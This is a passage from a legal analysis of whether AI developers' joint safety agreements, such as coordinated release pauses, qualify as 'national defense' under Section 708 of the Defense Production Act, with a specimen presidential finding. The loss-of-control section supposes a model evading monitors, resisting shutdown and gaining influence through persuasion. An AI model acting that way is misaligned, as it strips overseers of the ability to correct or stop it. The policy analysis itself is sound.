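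How well an agreement fits the definition depends mostly on the harm the companies want to prevent. A model that helps someone break into a power company raises different questions from one that helps a terrorist make a virus. Both cases are easier to fit into the definition than a model that escapes its developer's control without an attack.

### Protecting power grids and banks from AI-enabled attacks

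Congress defined critical infrastructure in Section 702 as "any systems and assets, whether physical or cyber-based", so vital that their "degradation or destruction" would have a debilitating impact on national security. National security here includes economic security and "national public health or safety".

This wording is somewhat broader than a similar definition elsewhere in federal law, reproduced on govinfo, because it covers a system's degradation as well as its "incapacity or destruction." A payment network running at a tenth of its normal speed, for example, is degraded but not incapacitated. The harm also need not be military, since a failure that endangers public health can be enough. The main limit is the word "debilitating," which presumably excludes an ordinary data breach at a single retailer.

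Power grids and banks as a whole clearly pass this test. In a separate statute on infrastructure, Congress found that business, government and the national security agencies increasingly depend on networks that include telecommunications, energy, financial services, water and transportation. It also found that reliable infrastructure services are "critical to maintaining the national defense". These findings aren't part of the Act, but they make it hard to argue that protecting a bank's computers has nothing to do with defense.

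Supporters of an AI safety agreement would still have to show that frontier AI threatens such systems and that the developers' plans would reduce the threat.

The evidence for a threat became much stronger in 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, had found thousands of software vulnerabilities by early June. The model can also work out how to exploit them, which greatly shortens the time a hacker needs to prepare an attack. The UK's AI Security Institute separately found that Mythos could sometimes complete a long attack on a corporate network. Utilities, hospitals and banks use much of the same software as everyone else, and small ones are often slow to install fixes. If a model finds flaws faster than they can fix them, anyone with access to the model has a chance to attack.

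This is evidence about what models can do, not evidence that anyone has used one to shut down a power grid. A corporate network is also separate from the equipment that controls a power station, although attackers can sometimes reach that equipment through the network. The same ability helps defenders, because someone has to find a flaw before anyone can fix it. Whether a model makes infrastructure safer or less safe therefore depends a great deal on who gets it first, and developers could coordinate on that.

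### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump accepted much of this reasoning when he signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, although his administration had generally resisted measures that might slow AI development. Lewis Brisbois' *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* (2026), a law firm's summary, attributes the change to new models that could find and exploit flaws on a large scale.

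The official text appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets up several connected arrangements:

- Agencies develop classified tests of the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses them to decide which models are "covered frontier models".
- Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
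- Developers and the government work together to choose the partners that get early access, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.
- The Treasury Department, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators. It coordinates the search for software flaws, confirms the ones that people find, and helps to prioritize and distribute the fixes.
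- The Department of Homeland Security makes it easier for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

According to SiliconANGLE, an earlier draft asked for access up to 90 days before release. Even at 30 days, the order is probably the best official support for this reading of the Act, because it treats decisions about who can use a frontier model, and when, as a way to protect critical infrastructure. A defender of a Section 708 agreement could argue that the developers were doing together what the President had already asked each to do separately.

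The order also weakens Ball and Frazier's argument from May that vetting frontier models had little connection to a specific national defense effort. The clearinghouse is at least a specific federal effort, with named agencies and a defined job. An agreement among developers to avoid duplicate work by looking for flaws in different software would plainly support it.

But the order doesn't mention the Defense Production Act or antitrust law. The President relied on his general authority under "the Constitution and the laws" and made no finding under Section 708. The pre-release arrangements are between each developer and the government, so they don't show that rivals need to make promises to each other. The tests used to determine which models the order covers measure only cyber capabilities, so the order offers little support for an agreement about biological weapons or about models that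 deceive their developers.

### How close must the connection be?

The best objection to the infrastructure argument is that it could justify almost anything. Most improvements to widely used software make power companies and banks slightly safer. If that were enough, makers of email programs could ask for an antitrust defense whenever they wanted to agree on a release schedule. A court might prevent this by reading "protection" to mean work on the infrastructure itself, such as guarding a substation or repairing a bank's network. The senator who proposed the 2003 amendment seems to have had that kind of work in mind.

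That reading is probably too narrow. In ordinary English, protecting a dam includes keeping explosives away from it as well as strengthening its concrete, and Congress didn't limit the means. But the objection does show that supporters need a close connection to infrastructure. They should be able to name the capability that worries them and the kind of infrastructure it threatens, and explain how the agreed step would reduce the danger. Developers could probably do this for a model that had passed the NSA's threshold, especially if they were holding it back while operators installed fixes, but not for a general promise to develop AI responsibly.

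The argument works best for some cooperation that other laws may already protect. A 2015 law shields companies from some liability when they share information about cyber threats. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reports that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the law's protections through 2035. A stopgap keeps them in force only until December 11, 2026. While they last, developers may not need Section 708 to warn each other about a particular attack. The 2015 law seems much less useful for discussing what an unreleased model can do, and it wasn't written to protect an agreement to delay a release.

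On balance, the critical infrastructure argument is the strongest one for treating AI safety as national defense. It should succeed for agreements that deal closely with cyber capabilities. It also doesn't depend on who or what causes the damage, because the definition of critical infrastructure doesn't mention an attacker.

The infrastructure argument is weaker for a biological weapon, which harms people directly. Mass illness would overwhelm hospitals and leave power companies short of staff, so one could describe preventing it as infrastructure protection. But this treats the main harm, the harm to people, as secondary, and an official would do better to rely on another part of the definition.

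### Are AI models and data centers themselves critical infrastructure?

Another argument is that the AI industry's own systems have become critical infrastructure. The text gives this some support because it covers "any systems and assets", and a data center is a physical asset and a trained model is a cyber-based one. Large data centers also run software for banks, hospitals and government agencies, so the sudden loss of several could be debilitating.

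The case for models is weaker than the case for data centers. Whether a system fits the definition depends on what would happen if the country lost it. If one company's model stopped working, most customers could switch to a rival's with some expense and inconvenience. That may change if hospitals or utilities come to depend on a particular model for work that nothing else can do.

The June order's wording slightly favors treating AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure as separate groups. It calls for collaboration with "the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure", and its examples of operators don't include an AI company. This is only weak evidence, because the drafters weren't interpreting the Act.

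The larger problem with this argument is that protecting infrastructure, such as a power station, means keeping it running, while people who work on AI safety mostly worry about what a model might do when it is running normally. If models are critical infrastructure, developers could justify cooperating to guard them against sabotage or to keep data centers working during an attack. They might also be able to justify measures against theft, although a thief who copies a model leaves the original intact and so doesn't obviously degrade or destroy it.

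The argument is especially awkward for a pause. Supporters would have to say that AI models are so vital that the country can't do without them, and that companies should therefore agree to withhold them. These claims can be reconciled, since nobody yet depends on an unreleased model, but supporters would do better to argue that a pause protects other infrastructure from AI.

### Emergency preparedness

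The definition of national defense also includes emergency preparedness activities under Title VI of the Stafford Act. Title VI clearly covers accidents, unlike the Defense Production Act's definition of homeland security. The U.S. Code defines a "hazard" as an emergency or disaster that results from a natural disaster or from "an accidental or man-caused event". Emergency preparedness consists of measures "designed or undertaken to prepare for or minimize the effects of a hazard" on civilians, to deal with the immediate emergency, and to make urgent repairs to vital utilities and facilities.

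A serious AI accident would fit the definition of a hazard. If an AI system managing water supplies failed and left several cities without water, the event would be man-caused, even though nobody intended it, because people built the system and chose to use it. If a court thought the system's own behavior had broken the causal link to those choices, the event would still be accidental. But the definition also requires an emergency or disaster. Deceptive answers from a model during testing aren't a hazard in this sense, although they might be a warning of one.

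The list of preparedness measures also suggests that frontier AI safety could fit. For "anticipated hazards", Congress included setting up organizations, making operational plans and "supporting agreements", conducting research, and providing warning systems. AI developers could do useful work under several of these headings, such as agreeing on how to alert each other and the government about a dangerous failure, or how to shut down copies of a model running on several companies' computers.

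### Preparing for a disaster is different from preventing one

The best objection is that these provisions concern the effects of a disaster, whereas most AI safety work tries to prevent one. Title VI's examples include shelters, stockpiles, evacuation, firefighting and debris clearance. The U.S. Code authorizes the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to study the best methods of "treating the effects of hazards".

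FEMA's general duties, set out in *6 USC 314*, support the same reading. The statute lists "mitigation", which means sustained action to reduce or eliminate long-term risks, separately from "preparedness", which means planning and training. One could argue that Congress uses "mitigation" for reducing risks in advance, and that it chose a different word for the Defense Production Act.

This last argument is weaker than the text of Title VI. The list of duties is in another statute, and minimizing the effects of a hazard already sounds a lot like mitigation. Neenan and Nicastro also mention that the government used the Act to prioritize contracts for hurricane mitigation in Louisiana in 2013.

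Preparing for a hurricane can only reduce the damage, because nobody can prevent the hurricane itself. AI developers can often prevent the dangerous event, for example by training a model not to attack hospitals. Securing the hospitals' computers is more like building a levee, and Title VI comfortably covers that kind of protection.

Some measures fall between prevention and preparedness. A plan to detect and shut down a misbehaving model in its first few hours would prevent most of the harm, but it is also a natural example of an emergency plan, so supporters could reasonably claim it as preparedness. They would find it much harder to make that claim for an agreement not to train the model at all.

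### Can a private company's work be "pursuant to" Title VI?

Another problem with relying on emergency preparedness is that if several AI companies wrote a disaster plan by themselves, they wouldn't be acting pursuant to Title VI, even if FEMA would have asked for the same plan. The FEMA Administrator is responsible for carrying out the title, and *42 USC 5195*, which states its purpose, makes the federal government and the states jointly responsible for emergency preparedness.

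The government could probably fix this. The FEMA Administrator may prepare, sponsor and direct federal plans and programs, and may delegate preparedness responsibilities to other agencies with the President's approval. Another provision, which OpenJurist reproduces, lets FEMA use "voluntary and uncompensated services by individuals or organizations". FEMA could therefore start a program for AI disasters, delegate the technical parts to an agency that understands frontier models, and give tasks to developers who volunteer.

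The COVID-19 pandemic provides a rough precedent. The Congressional Research Service notes that FEMA made agreements with manufacturers and distributors of medical supplies to coordinate information sharing. That emergency had already begun, though, and FEMA later acknowledged that it may not have had enough trained staff to manage its use of the Act. FEMA seems unlikely to have more experts on AI than it had on medical supplies, so the ability to delegate would matter.

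Emergency preparedness is therefore a good basis for joint warnings and response plans, provided FEMA or its delegate adopts them as part of a federal program. But it is a poor basis for most efforts to make the models themselves safer.

### Homeland security

"Homeland security" sounds as though it should cover any serious danger inside the country, but the Act's definition is about terrorism. Congress wrote that the term "includes efforts" to:

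- prevent terrorist attacks within the United States
- make the country less vulnerable to terrorism
- minimize the damage from a terrorist attack in the country
- recover from such an attack

One could argue that the list leaves room for other threats, since it begins with "includes" and the Department of Homeland Security deals with many. But when every example in a list shares a feature, courts tend to assume that anything they add should share it too. A broader reading would also make the separate references to emergency preparedness and critical infrastructure largely redundant. Congress accepted some overlap in this definition, but this reading would create much more.

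Within this limit, the text strongly supports coverage, since prevention comes first on its list. A model might be able to guide someone with modest training through producing and spreading a dangerous pathogen. Developers might test each other's models for this ability, tell each other how users had bypassed their safeguards, or agree not to release such a model until the safeguards worked. These are all efforts to prevent terrorist attacks, or at least to make the country less vulnerable to them.

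The same safeguards would also stop people who aren't terrorists, but that wouldn't matter much. The Act doesn't define terrorism, so some cases would be difficult. A hostile government's attack might count as war instead, and a criminal who wants a ransom isn't a terrorist in the usual sense. But a developer can't build a safeguard that works only against terrorists, and an effort to prevent terrorism still counts as one if it has other benefits.

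The geographical limits are also less strict than they look. Three of the four items refer to attacks in the United States, but the item on vulnerability refers to terrorism generally, so it could cover a pathogen that a terrorist releases abroad and that spreads to the United States.

A more serious objection is that the danger may be too speculative. Bullock and colleagues offered mostly warnings about biological weapons, and the June order doesn't supply the missing evidence, but government testing might. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate their models before release. The center will look at cybersecurity, misuse and broader national security risks. If it found that a model gave real help to someone trying to make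 a biological weapon, the homeland security argument would be much stronger.

The center's testing would also give the developers a federal program to support. The Secretary of Homeland Security would be a natural official to approve that program, since the secretary already judges Title I programs outside the military and energy fields, as Neenan and Nicastro explain.

H.R. 7688, now before the U.S. Congress, would add a partial alternative for biological risks, because its public health wording could cover an engineered epidemic regardless of who caused it. But like Title VI of the Stafford Act, the bill emphasizes preparing for and responding to emergencies such as epidemics, so it would do more for companies that make vaccines than for developers trying to stop a model from helping someone create the disease.

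Homeland security fits less well overall than emergency preparedness because it covers fewer kinds of harm, but it is clearly the better fit for an agreement to prevent terrorists from misusing AI.

### Military production and "directly related activity"

The definition begins with programs for "military and energy production or construction". The argument that frontier AI safety fits here isn't far-fetched, because the armed forces now use frontier models. The Washington Examiner lists seven companies that have agreed to let the Pentagon use their AI models in classified systems: SpaceX, OpenAI, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Google. Previously, Anthropic's Claude was the only AI tool the Pentagon allowed there.

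Producing a model that helps the military analyze intelligence or plan operations is plausibly military production. Producing it well includes making sure that it follows its instructions and that an enemy can't manipulate it. Developers could therefore defend a joint program to test models for military use. CSET offers some general support, arguing in its paper on the Act that the law isn't limited to military equipment and that its application to AI could be substantial.

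But CSET focused mainly on securing what AI development needs, including hardware, data, talent and computing power. That is closer to how presidents normally use the Act for military purposes. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* quotes a June 11, 2026 memorandum in which Trump made a threat finding in the words Section 708 requires. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* explains that he was responding to constraints on munitions production. Cooperation among weapons makers can help the country get more munitions, whereas AI developers that cooperate on safety may give the military better models but will often be agreeing to produce less, or to produce it later.

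The best objection is that most frontier models are general-purpose commercial products. The military also buys trucks and word processors, but that doesn't make every agreement among their makers national defense. An agreement limited to models in military programs could fit the definition, but it would leave out most of the models and risks that concern people who work on AI safety.

The Pentagon might also oppose the agreement. Anthropic resisted demands to loosen its safeguards on military use, and Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, then called the company a "supply chain risk". The dispute led to several lawsuits. Military leaders may see some safety restrictions as an obstacle to defense, and another official would find it difficult to approve those restrictions on the grounds that they support military production.

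The words "any directly related activity" might allow a broader agreement to cover research into hidden flaws that affect both military and commercial versions of a model. They probably wouldn't extend to safety research that helps the military only by improving American AI in general.

The phrase "any directly related activity" appears in the definition's first sentence but not in the second, which adds critical infrastructure protection and emergency preparedness. Supporters who rely on infrastructure protection therefore have to show that an activity is itself infrastructure protection, because they can't safely claim that being directly related to it is enough.

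Designating frontier AI as a critical technology wouldn't solve this either. Safety testing could then count as one of the Act's "services", but not every service helps provide for the national defense.

### Loss of control with no attacker

Many proposals for pauses and other limits come from a different worry, that a developer will build a system people can't correct or shut down. Suppose a company uses a new model for most of its own research, and the model starts to evade its monitors and resist attempts to turn it off. Nobody has stolen the model or told it to do harm, and it hasn't yet damaged anything outside the company. Other developers are close to building similar models, and all of the companies want to agree to stop.

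The definition deals with this case badly, for reasons that vary from item to item.

| Part of the definition | Covers an accident with no attacker? | Covers prevention? |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure protection | Yes, if it threatens infrastructure | Yes |
| Emergency preparedness | Yes, if it could cause an emergency or disaster | Doubtful, apart from stopping an accident early |
| Homeland security | No, because there is no terrorism | Yes, for terrorist attacks |
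| Military production | Perhaps, for models in military programs | Perhaps, as part of making those models reliable |

Emergency preparedness covers the kind of event that frontier AI safety coordination would address but mostly not the kind of response, while homeland security covers the response but mostly not the event. An official can't combine the event from one with the response from the other, because an agreement has to fit at least one of them as Congress wrote it.

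This leaves critical infrastructure protection. The best argument is that a system outside human control would need computers, electricity and money to keep operating, and might break into other people's networks to get them. It might also interfere with communications or power supplies to stop people from disconnecting it. A model with strong cyber capabilities could do great damage this way, and the NSA's tests could help identify such models. Developers could then agree on how to contain any model above a certain threshold, to protect the networks it might attack.

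This argument is respectable, but several of its steps are uncertain. An official would have to predict both that developers might lose control of a future system and that the system would then damage vital infrastructure. Evidence that a model can attack a network on command supports only part of that prediction. Tests in which models tried to escape their developers' computers or disable monitoring would be more relevant.

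Even if officials accepted the argument, it would cover only some of the ways people might lose control of AI. Companies and governments could gradually hand over so many decisions to AI systems that they could no longer take them back. A system could also gain influence by persuading people, without breaking into anything. The power grid and the banks might work normally throughout, and a system acting to keep itself running would have good reason to maintain them.

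Developers could still worry about those outcomes while carrying out an agreement to protect infrastructure, but the antitrust defense covers only actions within the approved agreement. If developers agreed to contain models that could attack networks and then also held back models that couldn't, Section 708 might not protect the additional restraint.

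## What must the government find before an agreement takes effect?

An agreement to contain models that can attack networks might fit the definition of national defense, but Section 708 requires separate decisions by the President, the sponsoring official and the Attorney General before the agreement can take effect. A president could make the threat finding about frontier AI fairly easily. The Attorney General must find that nothing less harmful to competition would work, which should be much harder, although recent notices suggest that officials don't have to explain that finding in public.

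### The threat finding

Under Section 708(c)(1), the President may consult industry about an agreement after finding that "conditions exist which may pose a direct threat". The threat can be to the national defense itself or to the programs that prepare the country for it.

The words "may pose" set a low bar. The President only has to find that present conditions could amount to a threat, not that harm is likely. A President who thought AI-enabled hackers had a one in twenty chance of shutting down part of the power grid in the next few years could honestly make this finding. Congress required more elsewhere in the Act. For instance, before using Title I to control the civilian distribution of a material, the President must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that the government can't otherwise meet its defense needs without significantly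 disrupting the market.

"May" presumably still means more than "could conceivably", or the finding would exclude nothing. The conditions also have to "exist" already, even if the harm is in the future. Models that can find and exploit software flaws exist now, but a president worried about a system that someone might build in five years would have to point to something present, such as test results or the pace of development.

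"Direct" seems to describe how the conditions would lead to harm, rather than how likely the harm is. An official can be unsure whether an attack will happen but should be able to describe it in a few steps: a model finds a flaw, an attacker uses it, and a utility loses control of its equipment. A threat is much harder to call direct if it depends on companies and governments gradually handing decisions to AI systems over many years. That could turn out to be the greater danger, but a threat's size doesn't make it direct.

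### Who acts for the President

Section 708(c)(2) lets the President delegate "the authority granted to the President in paragraph (1)" to a Senate-confirmed official. It isn't entirely clear whether that authority includes the finding itself or only the consultations that follow it. The Department of Energy's regulations on voluntary agreements (Code of Federal Regulations, 2025) refer to a "finding by the President". A company that may later have to prove that the government followed Section 708 would be safer with a finding signed by the President.

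The delegate must consult the Attorney General and the FTC at least ten days before consulting industry, and the Attorney General must approve the industry consultation. The Attorney General can therefore stop an agreement before anyone has drafted it. An expert on AI models whom the Senate hasn't confirmed can't hold the delegated authority, but the energy regulations let the secretary assign the work of developing an agreement to an officer they supervise. A sponsor of an AI agreement could presumably do the same.

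Section 708(c)(3) contains one shortcut. If an event "degrades or destroys critical infrastructure", the President can personally determine that a specific agreement is necessary to meet the resulting defense needs. The delegate can then skip the early consultation with the Attorney General and the FTC, but the Attorney General must still make the later finding. The shortcut could help after an AI-enabled attack on the power grid, but it can't be used to prevent one because it applies only after the damage has occurred.

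The sponsoring official also needs procedural rules. FEMA has had rules for Section 708 since 1981, and the Department of Energy notes that five departments, including Commerce and Defense, concurred in them. The Department of Energy wrote its own rules anyway in 2025. An official sponsoring an AI agreement might save several months by using FEMA's.

Those energy regulations also require the department to send the Attorney General a proposal before drafting meetings begin. The proposal must state the agreement's purpose, its likely participants and the "factual basis" for the threat finding. A similar proposal for an AI agreement could contain test results that the government or the developers didn't want to publish.

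### The certification and the necessity finding

Once the participants have a draft, Section 708(f) requires two more decisions. The official who will administer the agreement must approve it and sign a certification that the country needs it for the purpose set out in Section 708(c)(1), which is to help provide for the national defense. Because this official sponsors the agreement, they will rarely doubt that it is needed.

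The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC chairman, must then find in writing that this purpose "may not reasonably be achieved" through an agreement or plan "having less anticompetitive effects" or without any agreement or plan. The Attorney General must publish this finding in the Federal Register, but Congress didn't expressly require the President to publish the threat finding.

The word "may" means different things in the two findings. The President can act because something may be true, but the Attorney General must find that the purpose "may not reasonably be achieved" another way, which means roughly that no reasonable alternative would work. For a coordinated pause, the Attorney General would have to consider shorter pauses, narrower ones, and separate arrangements between each developer and the government. The word "reasonably" allows some discretion, since an alternative that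 would take ten years or cost a fortune needn't count.

The necessity finding is easier to meet than the rule of reason in one respect, because the Attorney General doesn't have to decide whether an agreement's benefits outweigh its harm to competition. An agreement could greatly harm competition and still meet the requirement if no less harmful option would achieve its purpose.

The finding therefore depends heavily on how officials describe the purpose. If the purpose of a pause is to give hospitals and utilities time to install fixes, the Attorney General can ask whether they could get that time in some other way. If the purpose is "to coordinate a pause among frontier developers", only an agreement among frontier developers could achieve it, and the finding would be circular. An Attorney General who took the test seriously would insist that officials describe the purpose in the first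 way.

A plan of action needs the same approvals as an agreement, so approving a general agreement to cooperate on AI safety wouldn't protect a later plan to delay a particular model. Renewal after five years requires a new certification and a new necessity finding, but the wording doesn't require a new threat finding. The models that prompted an agreement could be obsolete well before it came up for renewal.

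### The munitions determination of June 2026

Presidential Determination 2026-15, which President Trump signed on June 11, shows how little a president needs to write. Trump made the threat finding in one sentence, using the statute's words, and gave his reasons in the next (Federal Register, 2026). He wrote that "systemic constraints in the munitions industrial base" may impair the country's ability to produce, sustain and expand its supply of munitions, missiles and equipment. His examples were limited production capacity, fragile supply chains, long-lead dependencies (parts that companies must order far in advance) and related bottlenecks.

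The determination includes no figures and no estimate of how likely a shortage is. The President found that constraints that "may" impair production "may" also threaten the national defense. He then delegated his authority to the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense), subject to the consultation and approval that Section 708(c)(2) requires.

The reasons are about munitions, but Trump gave the secretary authority over voluntary agreements "to help provide for the national defense", with no further restriction. Read literally, that wording might let the Pentagon sponsor an AI safety agreement without a new finding. But that would be a poor way to start one, because an opponent could point out in court that a shortage of missile parts has nothing to do with the dangers of an AI model.

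The text is short, but Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official in charge of industrial base policy, said that it had taken nine months. *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* (Roque, 2026) quotes him as saying that the agreements would let suppliers "communicate and work together, essentially collude". "Collude" was an unfortunate word, but it fairly describes why companies would want an antitrust defense.

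Describing the planned conversations in Defense One's *Defense Business Brief* (2026), Cadenazzi mentions electronics, rocket motors and ammonium perchlorate, an ingredient of rocket fuel, and says he wants to include tire makers. According to Edwards (2026), in *Michael Cadenazzi*, companies could also share information about their workforces, engineering, and processes for certifying and qualifying products. Certification is the closest of these to AI safety work because it involves checking that a product does what it should, but the aim here is to increase weapons production.

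No voluntary agreement on munitions appears to have been published by early December 2026. On the day the news broke, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Taps Defense Act to Boost Stockpiles Worn by Iran War* (2026) reported that it wasn't clear what such agreements would add to the government's existing dealings with contractors. Those dealings have continued. In August, the Pentagon signed $3 billion in framework agreements with Northrop to help triple production of PAC-3 missile interceptors and quadruple production of THAAD missile interceptors (Edwards, *DOW Signs $3B in PAC-3, THAAD Production Deals With Northrop*, 2026). The Pentagon also gave contractors 21 days to submit plans for making more weapons, and as of September it was keeping those plans private (Oliverio, *The Pentagon asked industry how fast it could make more weapons*, 2026).

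Neither step seems to have needed Section 708, because each company dealt with the government, not with its rivals. So a president can make a threat finding quickly and see no results from it for months. AI developers who hoped to use Section 708 in a crisis would want the finding, and preferably the agreement, in place beforehand.

### The nuclear fuel consortium

The Department of Energy has taken an agreement through the whole process, starting with Executive Order 14302 of May 23, 2025, *Reinvigorating the Nuclear Industrial Base* (2025). In it, President Trump ordered the Secretary of Energy to use Section 708 to seek voluntary agreements with nuclear energy companies, including agreements to buy enriched uranium together. Joint buying by competitors can raise antitrust concerns, so a legal defense would be useful.

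Trump did not write in the order that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense. He wrote that the United States depended heavily on foreign uranium and that its nuclear fuel industry had "severely atrophied". The Department of Energy's *Implementing Voluntary Agreements Under the Defense Production Act* (2025) nonetheless states that the President "effectively made such a finding" when he signed the order.

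This is a reasonable reading of the order, since a president who tells an official to use Section 708(c)(1) presumably believes that its condition is met. But it is a weak basis for a legal defense that companies may have to prove years later. Officials could hardly make the same argument about Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models, which doesn't mention the Act.

Trump's opening list of challenges in the nuclear order includes "a global race to dominate in artificial intelligence", and the energy department added that data centers would put more strain on the electrical grid. The government has therefore already used AI to support a Section 708 finding, but as a reason to produce more electricity, and nobody involved described AI itself as a danger.

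Progress after the order was fairly slow. The Department of Energy published its procedural rules in August 2025 and a draft agreement on November 17. Its *DPA Consortium Voluntary Agreement Open for Public Comment* (2025) gave the public one week to respond. Gail Slater, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, made the necessity finding on December 12. The Attorney General has delegated all of his Section 708 duties to the head of that division, so an AI agreement would probably go to the same office.

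The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2025) reports Slater's finding but gives no reasons beyond the statute's wording. It doesn't identify any less restrictive agreement that her office considered, or explain why one would have failed. It describes the purpose as "to establish a consortium and plans of action" that would ensure enough capacity in the nuclear fuel supply chain. This purpose is nearly circular, because companies can't establish a consortium without some sort of agreement.

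The energy department later revised the agreement and grouped the work under it into three plans of action: one on mining, converting and enriching uranium, one on making, using and recycling fuel, and one on workers, supply chains and finance. Omeed Assefi, Slater's acting successor, made new findings on April 17, 2026. The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2026) covers the revised agreement, and a second department notice with the same title (2026) covers the plans. Both appeared in the Federal Register on April 23, eleven months after the President's order.

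The summaries of both notices correctly refer to a voluntary agreement, but where the notices quote the official's finding, they use the statute's words about a "plan of action". This mistake is probably harmless, and the finding letters may be correct. AI companies relying on a notice with the same mistake to defend a pause would be wise to ask the government to correct it.

The nuclear case supports two views of the necessity finding. The cynical view is that the Antitrust Division will sign whatever the White House wants. Trump had told the Attorney General only to "consider" making the finding, but few officials would doubt that he wanted it made. The more charitable view is that the division did its substantive work in private, during the drafting meetings that its staff must attend, and that the revision of the agreement may partly reflect this. The notices don't show which view is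 right. Either way, nuclear companies were trying to increase the supply of fuel, which usually helps customers. An antitrust official has much more reason to resist an agreement to hold products back.

### What a finding about frontier AI might look like

The illustrative finding below applies the form of the munitions determination to the critical infrastructure argument, the most promising one for AI safety. No president has made such a finding.

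> I find that conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to the national defense. Artificial intelligence models can find and exploit software flaws on a large scale, critical infrastructure operators have limited capacity to repair those flaws, and developers face competitive pressure to release such models before the repairs are complete. These conditions may impair the ability of the United States to protect its critical infrastructure. I delegate to the Secretary of Homeland Security the authority under sections 708(c)(1) and 708(d) of the Act, subject to the consultation and approval that section 708(c)(2) requires.

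The Secretary of Homeland Security is a convenient choice because the department includes FEMA, which already has rules in place, and the government's cybersecurity agency. The Secretary of Commerce would also be plausible because that department tests frontier models.

Some parts of the specimen have close precedents, and others have none.

| Part of the specimen | Closest precedent | What would be new |
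|---|---|---|
| Conditions that may pose a direct threat | Munitions determination | Nothing |
| Limited capacity to repair flaws | Limited capacity to make munitions | The shortage is of repair work, not goods |
| Models that can find and exploit flaws | None | The industry's own product is a source of danger |
| Competitive pressure to release models early | None | Competition is part of the threat |
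| Impaired ability to protect infrastructure | Impaired ability to produce munitions | The aim is protection, not production |
| Delegation to a cabinet secretary | Munitions determination | Nothing |

The clause about repairs is the easiest to defend. It describes a bottleneck, much as Trump did for munitions, but here the shortage is of people and time to fix software. A cautious president might rely on this clause alone. It would clearly support an agreement in which developers used their models to help operators find and fix flaws. It could also support a short delay in releasing a model, to give operators more time.

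The clause about competitive pressure explains why the developers need an agreement, but it is riskier because it resembles the argument the Supreme Court rejected in *Professional Engineers*, that competition itself endangers the public. Officials can accept that argument under Section 708, but the President doesn't have to make it in the threat finding. Section 708(c)(1) concerns whether there may be a threat, not why companies can't deal with it separately. The sponsor could instead make the point in the proposal to the Attorney General, who will have to consider it anyway.

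### Does it matter that earlier findings were about supply?

The earlier findings and agreements dealt with shortages, which is their most important difference from the specimen. The munitions determination is about weapons and the nuclear agreement is about fuel. During the COVID-19 pandemic, companies joined an agreement on making and distributing critical healthcare resources, according to its title in FEMA's *Meetings To Implement Pandemic Response Voluntary Agreement* (2021). The Pentagon's two older arrangements give it access to commercial aircraft and merchant ships, according to Defense One.

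The nuclear consortium comes closest to an exception. Its members can discuss how to manage and recycle spent fuel, which is dangerous, but the stated reason is to keep reactors operating reliably rather than to protect the public from radiation. Trump's order also lists an approved safety design report among the milestones that could earn a company priority, but this makes safety a qualification for taking part rather than the purpose of the agreement.

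Opponents of an AI agreement could find some support for a supply requirement in the way others describe Section 708. Its heading in the U.S. Code begins *Voluntary agreements and plans of action for preparedness programs* and goes on to mention "expansion of production capacity and supply". The energy regulations use similar language. Opponents could argue that Congress meant agreements to increase output, and that an agreement to withhold a model would do the opposite.

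However, the operative text doesn't contain that limit. Under Section 708(c)(1), an agreement only has to "help provide for the national defense", and the section has no heading in the compiled text of the Act. The words about capacity and supply may be left over from an older version of the section. A heading can help a court interpret an ambiguous phrase, but it is a weak reason to add a requirement that the text leaves out. Since the definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, which often means stopping something harmful, it would be odd if every agreement had to produce more of something.

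Past agreements may have dealt with supply simply because that is what presidents wanted from industry. The lack of other precedents is still a practical problem, because officials have no earlier finding of danger to copy and the Antitrust Division has never approved an agreement whose participants would release less. A court might also scrutinize a new kind of finding more closely.

A president who wanted to go further could extend the specimen finding with a clause about developers losing control of their models. The munitions sentence works because a shortage of missile parts obviously weakens the armed forces. A clause about models that developers can't correct or shut down would also have to name the part of the definition that those models threaten. If that part is critical infrastructure, the clause would add little, because the finding already covers models able to attack networks.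 For any other part, the president would have no sentence from an earlier finding to adapt.

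## Is a declared emergency needed, and what if the Act lapses?

A president would not have to declare a national emergency before making a finding about frontier AI. Section 708 requires a possible threat, but it does not make the finding or the approvals that follow it conditional on an emergency. The Act's expiry date is a bigger problem, because the section that defines "national defense" expires even though Section 708 does not.

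### What the text requires

Section 708, as reproduced on govinfo, refers to an emergency only in subsection (o). That subsection gives a company a defense against a breach-of-contract suit if it broke the contract "during an emergency" mainly because it was carrying out an approved agreement. The section does not require an emergency for the threat finding or the antitrust defense.

Elsewhere in the Act, a declared emergency does expand the President's powers. Under Title III, the President must normally explain in writing why a purchase is essential to the national defense and notify Congress before making it. Spending more than $50 million on one shortfall requires an Act of Congress. According to the U.S. Code, the President can waive these requirements during a national emergency that Congress or the President has declared. The President can also waive them without a declared emergency,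 after personally determining that action is necessary to avert a shortfall that would severely impair national defense capability.

Congress enacted the present version of that waiver in 2009. The same law amended the sentence in Section 708 that contains the threat finding but didn't add an emergency condition to it. Courts usually assume that such a difference is intentional.

H.R. 7688 would let the President use Title I only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service. If the bill passed, a president would probably have to declare a national emergency before using Title I against a dangerous AI model that hadn't yet harmed anyone. The president could still make a threat finding to start a voluntary agreement, because the bill's limit applies to Title I.

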